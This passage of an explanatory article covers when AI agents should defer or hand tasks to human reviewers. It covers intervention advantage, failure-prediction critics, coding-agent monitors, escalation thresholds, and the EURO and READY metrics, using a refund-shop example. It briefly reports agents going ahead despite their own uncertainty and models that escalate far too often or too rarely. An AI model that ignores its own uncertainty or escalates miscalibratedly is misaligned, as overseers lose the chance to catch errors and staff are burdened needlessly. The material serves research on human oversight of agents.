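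Suppose the shop's staff get 95 percent of reviews right when they have 200 a day, but only 85 percent when they have 400. If the gate defers 200 requests, staff get 10 wrong. The shop then raises the threshold and defers another 200, on which the agent would have made 20 errors. Staff now get 60 of the 400 wrong, compared with 30 for staff and agent combined before the change. Selective risk may well have fallen, because the gate accepts fewer doubtful requests.

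The shop can test for this by mixing old requests, whose outcomes it already knows, into the review queue on both quiet and busy days. It can also hide the agent's proposed answer from half the reviewers to see whether the answer influences them.

### Equal risk, different decisions

When an agent is partway through a task, the shop also has to ask whether stepping in would still change the outcome. Intervention advantage is the expected gain from stepping in now over letting the agent continue:

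A(h) = E[U | step in, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is everything that has happened in the task so far, and U is the value of the outcome after costs.

Two refunds can each have an 80 percent chance of ending in a $20 error when only one is worth handing to an employee. In the first, the agent is looking at the wrong order but hasn't paid anyone. A handoff costs $5, and the employee gets the refund right 95 percent of the time, so the expected cost is $5 + $1 = $6, compared with $16 if the agent continues. The advantage of handing off is $10. In the second, the agent has already sent the money, probably to the wrong account, and the shop can't get it back. An employee can't change anything, so the advantage is −$5. A threshold on the risk of failure would hand off both refunds or neither. Lin and colleagues note that such a threshold is the best rule only if the advantage always rises with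 the risk.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an ideal expert, or quit. This gave them the results of all three actions in the same situation, which ordinary records never contain. They then trained the same kind of model on the same inputs to produce scores that predict different things, and chose two thresholds for each score. Regret is the average value lost compared with the best action, so lower is better.

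| Training target | Regret, main test | Regret, mostly mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Value of the handoff minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both values, as two scores | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the value of the handoff cut regret by more than 80% in the main test. Using the difference between the agent's and the expert's values did a little worse, probably because a difference near zero can mean either that both will succeed or that both will fail. If both will fail, it is best to quit.

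The failure score predicted failure fairly well in the main comparison, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But when the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent, and these two kinds of cases were mixed together all along the scale. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged. In the mid-task test, a standard gate on the failure score had slightly higher regret than handing over every time (0.286 versus 0.263).

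In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 replaced the ideal expert. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35 percent of tasks and achieved an overall success rate of 45 percent, while a gate on the failure score handed over 48 percent and achieved 37 percent. The agents were small models, and the expert was a stronger model, not a person. Gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, including HotpotQA. The benefit therefore depends on having an expert who can rescue some tasks but not others.

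For the shop, the hard part is collecting the data, because each trial handoff takes an employee's time. The shop may not need many trials, since Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept 92 percent of the gain with a quarter of the trial interventions.

### Stepping in before it is too late

Lin and colleagues describe the timing of a handoff as a stopping problem. Waiting gives the shop more evidence that the agent needs help, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime.

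Their data on first errors in ALFWorld, described in the last section, suggest that useful warnings have to come early. Both agents had a confidence of about 0.85 in their first step away from the goal, so a per-step gate with a threshold of 0.75 would usually have let the mistake through. At most one in ten runs with such a step succeeded, and when the step came early, only 3 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's did.

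From the published totals, about 78 percent of Qwen's runs without a wrong step succeeded, and about 71 percent of Llama's. Some of that difference must come from the games, since hard games lead to more wrong steps and more failures. Waiting for the agent's forecast of success on the whole task to fall would not have helped much either, because both agents became more overconfident late in their runs.

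However, an employee who takes over a refund would not have the agents' 50-step limit. The results show when the agents could no longer succeed on their own, but a person who took over later might still have completed many of those runs.

### Accurate warnings that lower the success rate

Even an accurate and early warning can do harm if the agent responds badly to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The table shows success rates on HotpotQA. The last column gives the upper limit on success if the system undid actions only in runs that would otherwise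 fail.

| Agent | No intervention | Best real intervention | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |

No intervention improved on leaving the agent alone, and every version lowered MiniMax's performance by at least 25 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded straight away. Undoing a single action often made the agent drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions.

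Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d).

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. Intervention rescued 12 percent of the failures and spoiled 56 percent of the successes. At those rates, the formula gives a break-even failure rate of 82 percent, so intervention should help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8 percent to as much as 8.6 percent. However, each pilot run had only about five successes, so the estimate of d, the share of successes spoiled, is very rough.

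The AUROC of 0.94 is uncertain because the critic's test set covered only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA, Qwen's success rate was 51 percent when the critic chose when to intervene and 49 percent when interventions came at random at the same rate. With 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance. The critic may therefore have been less accurate in use than in its test. But even perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points with this intervention, according to the upper limits in the table, which don't depend on the critic.

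The quality of the help also matters. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) compares monitors that advise a coding agent, and two of them had opposite effects although they intervened about equally often. The agent solved 15 of 50 tasks alone. With advice from HiSentinel, which intervened 242 times, it solved 22, gaining eight tasks and losing one. With advice from the other monitor, which intervened 284 times, it solved 10, gaining one task and losing six. When each piece of advice was reviewed, 45 percent of HiSentinel's interventions were judged beneficial, compared with 1 percent of the other monitor's. Fifty tasks is a small sample.

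None of these interventions passed the task to a person, and a warning would not disrupt a person's work the way it can disrupt an agent's. The same formula applies, with d as the share of successful tasks an employee would spoil. On the shop's blurred photos, if the employee's errors are unrelated to the agent's, r is 0.55 and d is 0.45. Since half of these requests fail, reviews raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. At $20 per error, that is worth $1 per request, but each review costs $5.

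### When a model does not act on its own estimate

Some systems have no separate gate and leave the model to decide when to ask for help. Lin and colleagues point out that such a model may produce a useful signal of uncertainty but go ahead anyway. They cite a test by Yeke and colleagues (2026) in which robotic agents carried on despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do.

The escalation tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how loosely a score's ability to predict failure can be connected to better handoffs. For three of the eight models, the table compares each model's estimate of its own accuracy with its implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The eight models' actual average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent.

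| Model | Estimate of its own accuracy | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | over 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | over 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 53% |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Mixtral was the most overconfident of the eight models on average, but also one of the most cautious. Model size didn't predict the threshold either. The threshold was 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 81 percent for a version with 397 billion parameters.

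As mentioned in the first section, GPT-5-mini's average hides large errors on individual sets of decisions. The estimate was 38 points too low on a set of loan decisions, which would send staff work that the model could do. On a set of decisions about toxic comments, it was 27 points too high, which would let errors through.

These estimates are indirect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how often each model escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, then found the figure that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalates loan decisions because they sound serious, this method will record that as low confidence. Some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the accuracy figure rose, so something other than accuracy probably influenced those rates.

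The fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B shows more clearly that estimating accuracy and applying the cost rule are separate problems. When it had an accuracy figure, it applied the rule almost perfectly. Without one, it usually made up a figure between 75 and 85 percent and did the arithmetic correctly, but only 48 to 68 percent of its decisions were right when errors were four times as costly as escalations. A gate outside the model can apply the rule just as reliably without training, but it also needs a good accuracy estimate.

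### Scoring the gate by its costs

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure called EURO that scores a confidence estimate by the decisions it leads to. Each threshold τ stands for a different balance of costs:

EURO = [(1 − τ) × right answers accepted + τ × wrong answers deferred] / [(1 − τ) × all right answers + τ × all wrong answers]

A perfect gate scores 1 and the worst possible gate scores 0. At the shop's threshold of 0.75, score A from the section on calibration gets 0.75 because it accepts everything. Score B gets 0.25 because it defers everything, but relabelling raises its result to 0.90. Expected calibration error is zero for both A and the relabelled B, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

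The paper also trains probes on the model's internal activations to estimate confidence. On tool calls, averaged over six models and all thresholds, the best probe had a EURO of 0.88 and the strongest baseline 0.78. But the probe's calibration error was higher, at 0.06 against 0.02, so a developer who chose by calibration would have picked the less useful score. On summaries of scientific papers, the probes were hardly better than the baselines.

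But EURO gives full credit for deferring a wrong answer, whether or not anyone corrects it. In the blurred-photo example, EURO is 0.78 for the gate at 0.75 and 0.56 for accepting everything, although accepting everything costs the shop $240 less.

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues propose, does include the reviewer. It calculates the reliability of the whole arrangement:

reliability = coverage × success rate of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success rate of reviewed cases

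The operator sets a reliability target and uses one set of cases to find the threshold that meets it with a margin while handing the fewest cases to a human. The operator then tests that threshold, unchanged, on new cases. The threshold qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability in the new cases reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They chose thresholds using half the questions and tested them on the rest, with a target of 76 percent. They assumed clinicians would get 90 percent of reviewed cases right. The last column shows the lowest clinician success rate at which the gate would still qualify.

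| Agent | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound | Clinicians must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no rate is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews because its confidence scores are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 fails because nearly all of its answers go out unreviewed and too few of them are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, none of which made a workable threshold, so every case went to a clinician.

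Agents whose scores predicted failure better did not always need fewer reviews. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC of all 16 agents but needed reviews for 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for the equally accurate MiniMax-M3. The nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than the target required. Comparing agents over a range of targets, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend, reduces the effect of such mismatches.

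High overall reliability can also hide a high error rate among accepted cases. Sonnet 5's figures imply that about 16 percent of its unreviewed answers were wrong. An operator who cares most about unreviewed errors should set a separate limit on selective risk. READY also allows a limit on severe losses, which serves a similar purpose to severity-weighted risk.

This test covers only gates that act once the agent has finished. If a person can step in during a task, the intervention changes what follows, so old recordings can't show how a new threshold would have worked. The operator has to run or simulate each policy instead. Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of this kind to future work.

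The clinicians' 90 percent is an assumption, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that the true rate may depend on which cases the gate sends them. The shop could easily overestimate its gate's reliability by testing its employees on a random sample of all 1,000 requests in the earlier example. They would get about 90 percent right, and the formula would give a reliability of 93 percent for a gate set at 0.75. But employees correctly handle only 77 percent of the requests this gate defers, so the true reliability is about 88 percent. The shop has to check employees' decisions on the deferred requests to find this out.
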